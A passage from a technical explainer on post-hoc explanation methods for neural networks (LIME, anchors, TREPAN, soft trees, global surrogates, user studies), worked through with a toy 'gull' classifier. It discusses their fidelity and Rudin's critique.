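This explains why methods often disagree about the same prediction. Han and colleagues also prove that if no linear model matches the network everywhere, any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood is inaccurate in another. For example, g(1,1) − g(1,0) − g(0,1) + g(0,0) is zero for any weighted sum g, but it is 3 for the gull network's logits. The sizes of g's errors on the four inputs must therefore add up to at least 3, so at least one error must be 0.75 or more.

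One experiment compared explanation methods on a network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 measurements. When the explanations were tested by setting features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients did best. When the test added random noise to the features instead, the plain gradient and its noise-averaged version did best. A deletion test can therefore favour methods whose neighbourhood of altered inputs resembles the changes made in the test.

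Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover a linear network exactly. If the network computes 2x and the input is x = 3, the gradient is 2, but LIME's coefficient is 6 because its on/off variable changes x from 0 to 3. They therefore prefer gradients for continuous data. But 6 is the right answer for someone who wants to know how much the feature added to the output compared with setting it to zero.

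More seriously, switching a feature on and off can miss its effect completely. For the function sin(x), switching x from π to 0 leaves the output at 0, so the feature would get a score of zero, although the function is falling steeply at x = π.

### A measurable error and a choice of form

Because a surrogate's error can be measured, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of it. Showing the intercept also helps. Fitted with equal weights, the surrogates for the gull, additive and either-mark networks all have coefficients of 1.5, but their intercepts are −1.75, −1 and −0.25, so they predict logits of −0.25, 0.5 and 1.25 for a bird with only a white head. All three logits have the right sign, so a user with the full surrogate could predict each network's answer for this bird. A bar chart of the coefficients leaves out both the intercept and the error.

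To test whether LIME finds the features a model uses, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regression models and decision trees that used at most ten words from any product review. LIME recovered more than 90% of these words on average. This is good evidence that LIME works when a short explanation exists, but a deep network may not have one.

The surrogate can also take a form other than a weighted sum, such as a tree or a rule. But no form can explain the model's answer if the parts the input is divided into can't represent what the model responds to. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so a list of superpixels can't explain the label.

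### Rules with stated precision and coverage

A weighted sum does not show which other inputs it applies to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a network that judges the sentiment of sentences. In one LIME explanation, the word "not" had a positive weight because the sentence contained "not bad". A user might wrongly expect "not" to count as positive in "not good".

"Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" proposes replacing the weighted sum of features with an if-then rule, called an anchor. For example, if a sentence contains "not" and "bad", the answer is "positive". A rule's precision is the share of the input's variants satisfying the rule that get the same answer from the network as the original input. Its coverage is the share of all variants that satisfy it. A rule is an anchor if its precision reaches a chosen threshold, which was 95% in the paper's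 experiments.

Suppose we generate variants of the gull by setting each of its three inputs to 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the both-marks network, the rule "white head" covers 50% of the variants, but its precision is also 50%, because half of the white-headed birds lack grey wings. The rule "white head and grey wings" has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 25%. For the either-mark network, "white head" alone has a precision of 100%. The anchors therefore show that one network needs both marks and the other doesn't. However, "grey wings" would be an equally good anchor for the either-mark network, and a user who saw only one of the two rules wouldn't learn that the other works too.

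With many features, there are too many possible rules to test them all. The search starts with an empty rule, adds one condition at a time and keeps the ten most precise candidates at each step. It estimates precision from samples and draws more samples when candidates are hard to tell apart. It returns the rule with the highest coverage among those that reach the precision threshold. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default implementation for text looks for the shortest rule instead, because coverage can take a lot of computation and short rules tend to have higher coverage.

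Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME on data about income, rearrests and loans. They used each explanation of an individual case to predict a model's answers for new cases. Anchors were right for 93.4% to 99.7% of the cases they covered, while LIME's weighted sums, applied to every case, were right for 65.7% to 81.0%.

This comparison favours anchors because they covered only 1% to 29% of the cases on average. When the researchers used LIME only where its surrogate gave a confident answer, with a cut-off chosen to match the precision of anchors, neither method consistently covered more cases. But to choose that cut-off, they needed the models' answers on the new cases, which an ordinary user doesn't have. The main advantage of an anchor is that a user can tell which cases it applies to.

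One anchor rarely covers much of a model's behaviour. On the rearrest data, anchors for one of the models each covered 4.8% of cases on average, while about ten anchors chosen to overlap as little as possible together covered roughly half.

Anchors are less useful near a decision boundary. One model gave a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction had nine conditions, including his race, age group and occupation. Hardly anyone else would meet all nine. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a LIME explanation may be more informative in such cases.

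### Choosing the neighbourhood

*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's many versions, sorts the method's problems into locality, fidelity, stability and running time. The first three depend on how the software samples variants of the input and which ones it counts as near.

For tabular data, LIME's default kernel width is ¾√n, where n is the number of features. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, consider this too wide to be local. They measured the root mean squared error (RMSE) between the surrogate's probabilities and the model's. For a neural network that classified wines from 13 measurements, LIME's error was 0.064 with a width of 0.1 and 0.499 with the default width of about 2.7. A surrogate that predicted a probability of 50% for every wine would have an error of at most 0.5. Part of LIME's error may arise because the test samples all came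 from a region around the input, while LIME draws samples from a much wider area and then weights them.

A very small width doesn't fully solve the problem, because the surrogate then describes fewer inputs and, if most samples are far away, a few nearby ones largely determine the coefficients. *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that the width is especially hard to choose when there are many features.

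It also criticises LIME's usual sampling for ignoring the connections between features. Suppose LIME changes a loan applicant's age from 55 to 20 but leaves her 30 years of work experience unchanged. No such applicant exists, so the network's response to her may mean little, as in a deletion test, but LIME still fits the surrogate to that response along with the others. *Anchors* has the same problem with photographs, because it keeps the superpixels in the rule and covers the rest of the picture with another image.

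### Why repeated runs disagree

Suppose LIME samples only three of the four gull variants. If the bird with grey wings but no white head is missing, the surrogate 3x2 − 1 fits the other three and puts all the weight on the wings. If the bird with a white head but no grey wings is missing instead, 3x1 − 1 fits and puts all the weight on the head. Each surrogate has an R² of 1 on its own sample but is wrong by 3 on the variant missing from that sample.

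Real runs use thousands of samples, but they draw them from far more possible variants of the input. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this instability the most frequent criticism of LIME and notes that, depending on the kernel width, runs can even give conflicting results. Fixing the random seed makes the software return the same explanation every time, but this only hides the uncertainty and doesn't reduce it.

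The example also shows why testers should measure fidelity on new samples. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) describes a common measure that compares the surrogate with the model on the inputs used to fit the surrogate. Both gull surrogates would get a perfect score on this measure. Han and colleagues recommend separate samples for fitting, tuning and testing, as in ordinary machine learning, and they know of no LIME implementation that does this.

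*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures how much runs agree by averaging the rank correlation between the scores from each pair of runs. The average is 1 if every run ranks the regions of a document in the same order.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examines how LIME's scores change when numerical inputs are replaced by ranges, such as "30 to 40" instead of an exact age. The scores changed in all six conditions, but only two of the changes were larger than those from rerunning LIME on the same data. Without this comparison, all six changes would have looked like effects of using ranges. The same check would be useful for any claim about LIME's scores and requires only a few extra runs.

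Explanations can also differ between similar inputs. Bodria and colleagues measure this by dividing the distance between two explanations by the distance between their inputs, and taking the largest ratio among an input's neighbours. For example, if two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and their explanations are 0.5 apart, the ratio is 5. A faithful explanation can still have a high ratio, because the network itself may treat similar applicants differently.

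*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a single local explanation reveals nothing definite about a complex model without a guarantee that the model is simple or that the explanation stays valid nearby. It therefore doubts that current methods would be appropriate under the EU's AI Act. This objection is strongest against a bare list of scores. A surrogate with a stated neighbourhood and an error measured on new samples provides some of the missing information, but only about that neighbourhood. A model's builder can also manipulate such explanations.

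### Surrogates with curves and branches

A weighted sum can't fit the gull network, so an obvious remedy is a more flexible surrogate. HF-LIME, a method by Shrestha and colleagues, uses splines, which join straight pieces with different slopes, and can include terms for combinations of features. With such a term, the surrogate 3x1x2 − 1 would fit all four gull variants exactly. HF-LIME also draws its samples directly from the neighbourhood of the input.

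Across five datasets and three types of model, HF-LIME's RMSE was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's. This improvement comes from both better sampling and a more flexible surrogate. Compared with LEMON, an earlier method that uses similar sampling but a linear surrogate, HF-LIME's error was 32% lower, which is a better estimate of what the splines contribute. The fit can still be poor. For the wine network with LIME's default width, the error fell from 0.273 with LEMON to 0.202 with HF-LIME, so the probabilities were still typically off by about 20 percentage points.

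Shrestha and colleagues claim that splines are about as interpretable as linear models, but they measure performance only by RMSE. HF-LIME also sums the contributions of all terms that involve the same feature or combination of features. A user who sees only these totals can't tell where a slope changes, although those changes are one source of the better fit.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, use a tree as the surrogate. They first fit an ordinary decision tree to the samples around the input, then turn it into a small neural network with gradual splits and adjust all the splits together to match the model being explained. A gradual split at an income of $30,000 treats $29,999 and $30,001 almost alike, while an ordinary split would put them in different branches. They report consistently higher fidelity than with LIME's usual surrogates on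 several tabular datasets, but their method requires more computation.

They measured fidelity, agreement between runs and agreement between the explanations of neighbouring inputs, but not whether people understand the surrogate. They argue that it remains readable because a user can still follow a path from the first split to a leaf. That path fully determines the output in an ordinary tree, but with gradual splits several leaves can contribute at once, so a single path may give only part of the explanation.

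## Surrogate models of the whole network

A LIME surrogate approximates the network near one input, so explaining a different prediction requires fitting a new surrogate. A global surrogate is a single model that imitates the network on all inputs. It is usually a decision tree, because a reader can follow the path from the first test to the answer.

### Growing a tree from the network's answers

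In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik introduced the classic method, TREPAN, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's predictions, then grows a decision tree to predict these new labels. Like LIME, it works for any classifier.

As an ordinary decision tree grows, it has fewer examples from which to choose each test. Four levels of yes-or-no tests divide 435 examples into 16 groups averaging about 27, and a test chosen from 27 examples may reflect chance. TREPAN can produce more data because the network can label any input. Before choosing a test, it generates new inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to that test, until it has at least 1,000 examples. It draws each feature's value separately, so some of these inputs combine values that never occur together. The tree then partly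 describes how the network responds to impossible cases, as a LIME surrogate can.

TREPAN extends the tree at the leaf where this could most improve its match with the network. A leaf's priority is the share of inputs that reach it multiplied by the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network disagree. The gull network has eight possible inputs and outputs "gull" only for the two with both a white head and grey wings. A tree without tests always outputs "not gull", so its single leaf has a priority of 1 × 2/8 = 0.25. After a test for a white head, half of the inputs reach the white-headed leaf, and the tree and the network disagree on half of those, so that leaf's priority is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The other leaf has no disagreements and a priority of 0. TREPAN therefore adds the test for grey wings to the white-headed branch, which completes the tree.

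It can also combine conditions in a single test, such as "at least m of these n conditions hold". The search starts with the best single condition and adds others, with or without raising m. For the gull network, it would arrive at "at least 2 of: white head, grey wings", and for the either-mark network, "at least 1 of" the same two. These tests distinguish the two networks, whereas integrated gradients and Shapley values gave them identical scores. The additive network gets the same tree as the either-mark network, because it also classifies any bird with at least one mark as a gull. A tree fitted to classifications can't show that the additive network's logit is higher with two marks than with one.

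### What to compare fidelity with

The gull tree agrees with the network on all 8 inputs. A surrogate that ignores the input and always answers "not gull" agrees on 6 of 8, so a fidelity of 75% here would not be evidence that a surrogate tracks the network. A fidelity figure therefore needs to be compared with a baseline, such as the agreement reached by always giving the network's most common answer.

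It also needs a stated set of inputs. Suppose the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so that 0.6 stands for a mostly white head, and the tree tests whether x1 and x2 are above 0.5. At (0.6, 0.6, 0), h1 is 0.2 and the logit is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the network outputs "not gull" while the tree outputs "gull". If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the same tree's fidelity to the same network is now 86%, and always outputting "not gull" scores 65%.

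Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on test examples from four datasets. They don't give the share of the most common answer, but we can compare fidelity with the agreement expected if the network and the extracted tree made unrelated mistakes. Two classifiers that are both usually right will often agree even then. With two classes and accuracies a and b, they would agree on a share ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of examples. The last column shows this value for the network and the tree.

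| Data | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of a tree trained on the data | Accuracy of the extracted tree | Fidelity | Agreement if mistakes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 72% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 81% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 87% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 84% |

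For heart disease, the tree must have reproduced many of the network's mistakes as well as its correct answers. For DNA promoters (stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene), the tree's predictions matched the true labels more often than they matched the network's predictions, so the tree is weak evidence about what that network does.

### Soft trees

Distillation trains a second model on a network's output probabilities, which carry more information than its answers alone. If a network gives a handwritten digit a 90% chance of being a 3 and an 8% chance of being an 8, the 8% shows that the image also resembles an 8. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) used distillation to train decision trees with gradual splits, on targets that combined the network's probabilities with the true labels.

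Each split computes the probability of taking the right-hand branch as

p = σ(x · w + b)

where x is the input, w is a list of weights called a filter, b is a constant and σ is the logistic function. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching its leaf, and each leaf holds one fixed set of class probabilities. Training adjusts all the filters and leaves together. An extra penalty, which halves at each level of the tree, discourages splits that send almost everything one way.

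A single soft split can reproduce all of the gull network's answers. With the filter (3, 3, 1) and b = −4, the sum inside σ is −0.4 at (0.6, 0.6, 0), the same as the network's logit. For all inputs between 0 and 1 where the logit isn't zero, the sum has the same sign as the logit, so the fidelity is 100% on both sets of inputs. But the split computes a different function from the network, since adding a white head to a bird with neither mark raises the sum from −4 to −1 while the network's logit stays at −1.

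On handwritten digits, a soft tree with eight levels reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on the true labels and 96.76% when trained with the help of a network that reached 99.21%. Frosst and Hinton don't report fidelity, but the accuracies put bounds on it. The network-trained tree and the network differ in accuracy by 2.45 points, so they must disagree on at least 2.45% of the test images. They can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which is at most 3.24% + 0.79% = 4.03% of the images. Fidelity is therefore between 96.0% and 97.6%. On a dataset of measurements of printed letters, the tree reached 81.0% and the networks used to train it reached 95.9%, so fidelity can't have been above 85.1%.

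### Fidelity, size and readable inputs

A bigger surrogate can match the network more closely, but it is harder to read. With inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, a tree for the gull network has a fidelity of 65% with no tests, 73% with one and 86% with two. More tests would keep raising the fidelity, but it would never reach 100%, because the network's boundary is slanted and each test compares only one input with a threshold. The soft split avoids this limit by testing a weighted sum of inputs, which is harder to read than a test on one input.

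Craven and Shavlik limited their extracted trees to 15 tests and didn't measure how fidelity changes with the limit. The extracted trees had fewer tests than trees trained directly on the data (10 compared with 155 for protein-coding DNA), but some of their tests combine several conditions and take longer to read. Counted by conditions, the extracted tree for protein-coding DNA is still smaller, with 36 compared with 155, but the one for promoters is larger, with 24 compared with 11. They used size as a proxy for comprehensibility and didn't test the trees on people.

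A soft tree requires the same choice. Frosst and Hinton found that averaging all the leaves was slightly more accurate than using only the most probable one, but the explanation then involves every filter in the tree, which is 255 for a full tree with eight levels. They use the most probable leaf, so the explanation is a path of eight filters.

The best compromise is also hard to compute. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that turns networks into trees in polynomial time, so the running time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. It is faster than the best known ways of learning trees from data or queries because it uses the network's internals. It assumes that the network's activations represent every partial path of the tree as a direction. The gull network's hidden layer doesn't meet this assumption for the tree that tests the head first,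 because it has no direction for "white head" alone.

A small tree helps only if people can understand its tests. A test for "white head" is meaningful by itself, unlike a test of one pixel's brightness. Each of the eight filters on a path has 784 weights, one for each pixel of the digit image. Frosst and Hinton display the filters as pictures, and one that separates 3 from 8 responds to the two places where extra strokes would close the 3. This works because the digits are centred and about the same size. In photographs, a bird's head can appear anywhere, so a filter over fixed pixels can't represent it.

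Researchers can also build a surrogate from concepts found inside the network. A replacement model does this for a language model. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) trained sparse features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the output of certain layers, then ran the language model with the features in place of those layers. Fidelity is the share of texts for which the most likely next word stays the same. To study one text, researchers can add the remaining error back as a constant, which makes the output match exactly. Suppose a "gull plumage" feature replaces h1 in the gull network but gives 0.9 where h1 is 1. The logit falls from 2 to 1.7. Adding an error term of 0.1 to the feature's output restores the logit to 2, but the 0.3 that this adds to the logit remains unexplained.

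### Rudin's argument against surrogates

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should not use surrogates to justify decisions about parole, medical treatment and similar matters. The argument runs as follows:

1. A surrogate that was completely faithful to the network would equal it. Nobody would then need the network, only the surrogate.
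2. Any other surrogate is wrong for some inputs. One that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time.
3. A user who can't tell whether an explanation is one of the wrong ones can't trust it, and so can't trust the network either.
4. Even where the outputs agree, the surrogate may use different features from the network.
5. People should therefore use a model that they can understand directly, which often costs no accuracy.

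Rudin illustrates the fourth step with COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in this data, and Rudin thinks COMPAS may use only those. Lakkaraju and Bastani's surrogate misled people in the opposite way, by omitting race when the classifier did use it.

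Rudin supports the last step by citing a model with three if-then rules, based only on age and past crimes, that predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which has more than 130 factors. She limits the claim mainly to data with meaningful columns. The heart disease network beat a tree trained on the same data by 13.5 points, which seems to contradict her claim, but the dataset has only 303 patients, and Rudin warns against judging readable models by old tree algorithms.

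### Replies to the argument

The first step is right about which model to use, but extraction is still useful. Frosst and Hinton intend the tree to replace the network, but they need the network to train it, because a tree trained without the network is less accurate. Exact replacements sometimes exist. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) lists compressing a model without changing its behaviour among the problems that optimisation methods can address, though the compressed model may still be too large to read.

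The third step is too strong for anyone who can run the network. They can compare the network's answer with the surrogate's for a given case and discard the explanation if the answers differ. They can also measure fidelity separately for each leaf, as *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) does. In the gull tree, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, fidelity is 93% in the "gull" leaf, 88% for birds whose heads aren't white enough, and 76% for those with white heads but not enough grey in the wings. A user would know to be more careful with the last group.

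REASONX lets users query a tree, for example to find which changes would alter an answer. State and colleagues say the results apply to the network only if the tree's fidelity is high. For a bird with a fully white head away from water, a query would give the gull tree's exact threshold, x2 = 0.5, but the network's answer changes when x2 passes 1/3.

People who receive an explanation from a company often can't run its model freely. *The Bouncer Problem* (2019) describes earlier work on "rationalization", in which researchers built surrogate trees that looked fairer than the model they imitated, with some loss of fidelity. A single input on which the tree and the model disagree would reveal the deception. *The Bouncer Problem* constructs its own misleading trees that agree with the model perfectly, so comparing their outputs wouldn't expose them.

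Comparing answers doesn't resolve the fourth step either. Resolving it requires inputs in which one thing changes and the rest stays the same, as with the duplicate columns in Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) trained surrogates on such inputs, using restaurant reviews that people had edited to change one concept, such as food quality. The surrogate learns to match the network's output for the original review. It also learns to predict the network's output for the edited review, given the original and a signal indicating what changed. The researchers report that the surrogate predicts about as well as the network and could replace it. But the surrogate is itself a neural network, so it is easier to test how a concept affects its output than to understand how it computes that output.

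Others reply that surrogates can be useful even though they are wrong in some cases. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that people rely on human experts whose explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements. They also cite an experiment in which radiologists found lung lesions more accurately with AI support that included heat maps. This supports approximate explanations in general, but isn't evidence about surrogates of a whole network.

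*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) compares explanations to simplified scientific models, which can produce understanding if researchers acknowledge the simplifications and test the results. On this view, a surrogate that describes the network imperfectly can still suggest a hypothesis about a disease, because researchers can test the hypothesis on patients.

Rudin's argument seems strongest where a readable model is just as accurate as the network, as in predicting rearrest. A surrogate then adds a second model to check and brings no benefit. Where no such readable model exists, a surrogate can still summarise what the network does. Rudin proposes calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which fits because fidelity measures how closely a surrogate's predictions match the network's.

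### Open language models as stand-ins for closed ones

Outside researchers don't have the weights of closed language models, so they often study an open model and hope the findings carry over. The open model then serves as a surrogate, though nobody fitted it to the closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

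Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text. For each question, they recorded a model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. They then deleted one sentence at a time and used the change in log-odds as that sentence's attribution score. For each pair of models, they calculated r², the squared correlation, which is 1 if one model's numbers are a linear function of the other's.

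The median r² was 0.718 for the log-odds and 0.451 for the attribution scores. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered the median for the attribution scores to 0.168. Models that gave similar answers therefore often differed in which parts of the text mattered to those answers.

Part of the gap comes from the lack of a comparison value. Suppose one model's log-odds for four questions with the answer "yes" are 2, 2, 4 and 4, and another's are 2, 4, 2 and 4. For four "no" questions, each model's log-odds are the same numbers with minus signs. Over all eight questions r² is 0.81 because the two models give the same answers, but within either group of four it is 0.

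Chlenski and colleagues found a similar effect. Among questions with the answer "yes", the medians were 0.498 for log-odds and 0.428 for attributions, and among "no" questions, 0.407 and 0.429. When they kept only questions that both models answered correctly, attributions agreed better than log-odds did. The result shows that agreement on answers is poor evidence of agreement on reasons, but not that attributions always transfer worse than predictions.

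An open model can still help explain a closed model's answers for some texts. When one sentence strongly supported the answer of the open model Qwen 2.5-14B, Qwen identified the sentence that most influenced the closed model GPT-4o 82% of the time. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words would have been right 63% of the time, and choosing at random 29%. On the remaining two-thirds of the questions, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. The study left out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which don't provide the probabilities that the test needs.

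### Surrogates written by a language model

A language model can also write the surrogate. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They trained eight models, including two neural networks, to predict death or disability after a stroke from 25 clinical measurements. They also made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed. GPT-6 Astra examined each of the 32 models three times. It could run calculations and get predictions for any patient it made up, but it couldn't see the weights.

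Each surrogate was a sum of three types of terms: a multiple of one input, a multiple of the amount by which an input exceeds a threshold, and a multiple of the product of two inputs. One such sum, 3x1x2 + x3 − 1, gives the gull network's logit exactly for all eight binary inputs. At (0.6, 0.6, 0), it gives 0.08 instead of the network's −0.4, so it fails at the same point as the tree.

On patients from a later period, the surrogates had an average R² of 0.976 with the models' log-odds. A constant would score 0, and Liu and Yang add a more demanding comparison, a mostly additive surrogate that an analyst fitted by standard methods, which scored 0.959. The analyst's surrogates had a median of 42 terms and the language model's had 128, about three times as many. Liu and Yang acknowledge that a clinician couldn't read a surrogate that long at a glance.

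The neural networks were the hardest to imitate, with an average R² of 0.941 and an average error of 0.269 in the log-odds. An error of that size would turn a probability of 50% into about 57%. Giving GPT-6 Astra the weights of the two unaltered networks raised R² only from 0.947 to 0.951.

The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and nearly always listed it first. A script written to look for the three kinds of planted flaw found all 24. The prompt named the three kinds, so the experiment doesn't show whether a language model would notice an unexpected one. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of those were real effects that were too small to pass, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that the researchers couldn't find in the model being examined.

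The study also tested the kind of discovery that Oh hopes for. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unaltered models, and 11% of them held in later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. Of the listed relationships that passed a check on the training data, 33% held. An ordinary regression search that didn't use the models or their surrogates did about as well, at 30%.

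## Experiments that compare the kinds of explanation

Heat maps, stored photographs, TCAV scores and decision trees can't be ranked on a common scale, but researchers can compare what people do with them, for example how well each one helps a person predict the network's next answer. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical reason for using prediction. It defines an explanation as successful if it gives a person an idea of the system that the system's later behaviour doesn't contradict. If someone wrongly concludes from the scores (1.5, 1.5, 0) that a white head is enough for the gull network, the network's answer for the first white-headed bird with brown wings will contradict that conclusion. The definition doesn't require faithfulness, since a simplified explanation can still lead to the right expectations.

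Three experiments from 2020 to 2022 tested people to compare several kinds of explanation. They had to predict a network's answers in one experiment, notice a planted flaw in another, and judge whether an answer was right in the third.

### Predicting the network's answers

In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students gave 2,166 answers about networks that either judged whether a film review excerpt was positive or predicted from tabular personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

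Each student worked with one kind of explanation at a time. LIME listed five words or columns with their weights, and anchors gave an if-then rule. A prototype model showed the most similar stored example and the words or columns that made it similar. A fourth method showed a series of small edits that would reverse the answer. The last group saw all four together.

In the test with new inputs (forward simulation), students studied 16 examples with the network's answers and then predicted its answers for 16 or 32 other inputs. They then reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the network's answers for those other inputs again. In the test with altered inputs (counterfactual simulation), students saw an input, its true label, the network's answer and an edited version of the input. They predicted the network's answer for the edited version, first without and then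 with an explanation of the original answer.

Four precautions made this test fairer than earlier ones. One was that students never had to predict an answer they could copy from an explanation, such as LIME's, which includes the predicted probability.

The researchers also measured each student's accuracy before showing the explanations. Students averaged 62.7% on reviews and 70.7% on incomes, compared with 50% for guessing. This baseline let the researchers separate the effect of the explanations from what students already knew or had learned from the examples.

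The third precaution was to use equal numbers of inputs that the network got right and wrong. The income network was right 83% of the time, so someone who knew everyone's true income could have predicted its answers 83% of the time without knowing anything about the network. With balanced inputs, the same strategy scores 50%.

Finally, students had to answer every question. In the gull example, the anchor "white head and grey wings" covers a quarter of the variants and gives the correct answer for all of them. A user who could skip the other variants would score 100%, but one who had to guess would score about 25% + 75%/2 = 62.5%.

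*Sparks of Explainability* describes a further control, in which one group sees heat maps that mark whatever stands out in a picture, regardless of the classifier. This control tests whether real explanations help only by making people pay closer attention to the task. People who saw these maps were worse at predicting the classifier's output than people who saw no explanation.

The table shows how many percentage points Hase and Bansal's students gained or lost after seeing the explanations. The first two columns of numbers group the answers by data and the last two group the same answers by test.

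| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25 | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchors | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype model | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53 |
| Edits leading to the opposite answer | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| All four together | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Of these changes, only LIME's gain on the income data and the prototype model's gain on altered inputs were statistically significant. The 95% confidence intervals run from 2.4 to 20.1 points for LIME and from 1.0 to 18.1 points for prototypes, so the true effects could be large or close to zero. With twenty comparisons, chance alone would produce about one significant result on average. The experiment also doesn't show that prototypes beat LIME on altered inputs, because LIME's interval there, from −5.3 to 15.8 points, overlaps most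 of the interval for prototypes.

The explanations in the prototype condition also came from a separate network with a prototype layer, not the network that LIME and anchors explained. They included importance scores for words or columns, so they were partly feature attributions.

Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them beside the input. In the test with new inputs, students couldn't look back at the examples, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned.

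One question shows how an explanation can fail. The edit replaced three words in a review, including "bittersweet", which became "teary", and the network's answer changed from positive to negative. The anchor for the original answer was the single word "bittersweet", so it didn't apply to the edited sentence and students had no rule to use. LIME gave small weights to the words that changed, which wrongly suggested that the answer would stay the same. Only 7 of 13 responses to this question were correct after students saw the explanations.

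### Language models in place of people

Later researchers have reused the before-and-after design. For example, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses it to test language models' explanations of their own answers. The closest recent counterpart to the 2020 comparison is *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), which tests several kinds of explanation with language models as the participants.

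The researchers tested three kinds of explanation for text classifiers: concepts from a sparse autoencoder, LIME's word scores, and short written reasons from another language model. They balanced the classifiers' right and wrong answers, as Hase and Bansal had done. When the language model Qwen-3.5-9B was the participant, concepts and word scores significantly improved its predictions, but the gains were smaller than the variation in its prediction scores between settings. Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4 gave similar results, with the clearest gains from concepts, but Llama-3.1-8B showed the reverse pattern.

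The gains may be small because the language models solved the classification task themselves. On several datasets, they matched more than 70% of the classifier's answers after reading only a description of the task and the class names. Always giving the true label would score 50%, so a score of 70% requires matching at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes (50% + 0.4 × 50% = 70%). The language models evidently make many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

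The quality of the explanation sometimes made no difference to the language model's score. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "D.D.S.", while another used "Scholarship" and "Professor". The average score was 0.712 with either method. Explanations helped most on hard tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance.

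Hiding the class names is an obvious remedy, but it lets an explanation succeed just by revealing them. If the labels are "Class 0" and "Class 1", participants have to work out what they mean from the examples and explanations. The researchers made up an explanation that linked each anonymous label to its real name, such as "surgeon", and it beat every genuine concept method. In the gull example, a participant who learned that "Class 1" means "gull" could answer from general knowledge of birds, without learning whether the network needs both marks.

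The four language models had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason step by step before answering, so stronger ones might use explanations better. Stronger models might also be easier to mislead. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to explain their own behaviour, and the explanations helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones. None of these experiments shows whether people would produce the 2020 results again.

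### Noticing a flaw that nobody has mentioned

A developer may want an explanation to reveal a flaw they don't already suspect. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested three kinds of explanation for this purpose: heat maps, TCAV and rankings of training examples by influence.

They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as a signal in the training images of one class. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To check that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as flawed if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the planted signal, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched for any of the three signals.

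With water as the signal, the gull network is sound by this definition. Adding water to a bird without both marks raises the logit only from −1 to 0, which isn't positive, so the answer stays "not gull". A network with a larger weight for water,

z = 3h1 + 5h2 − 1

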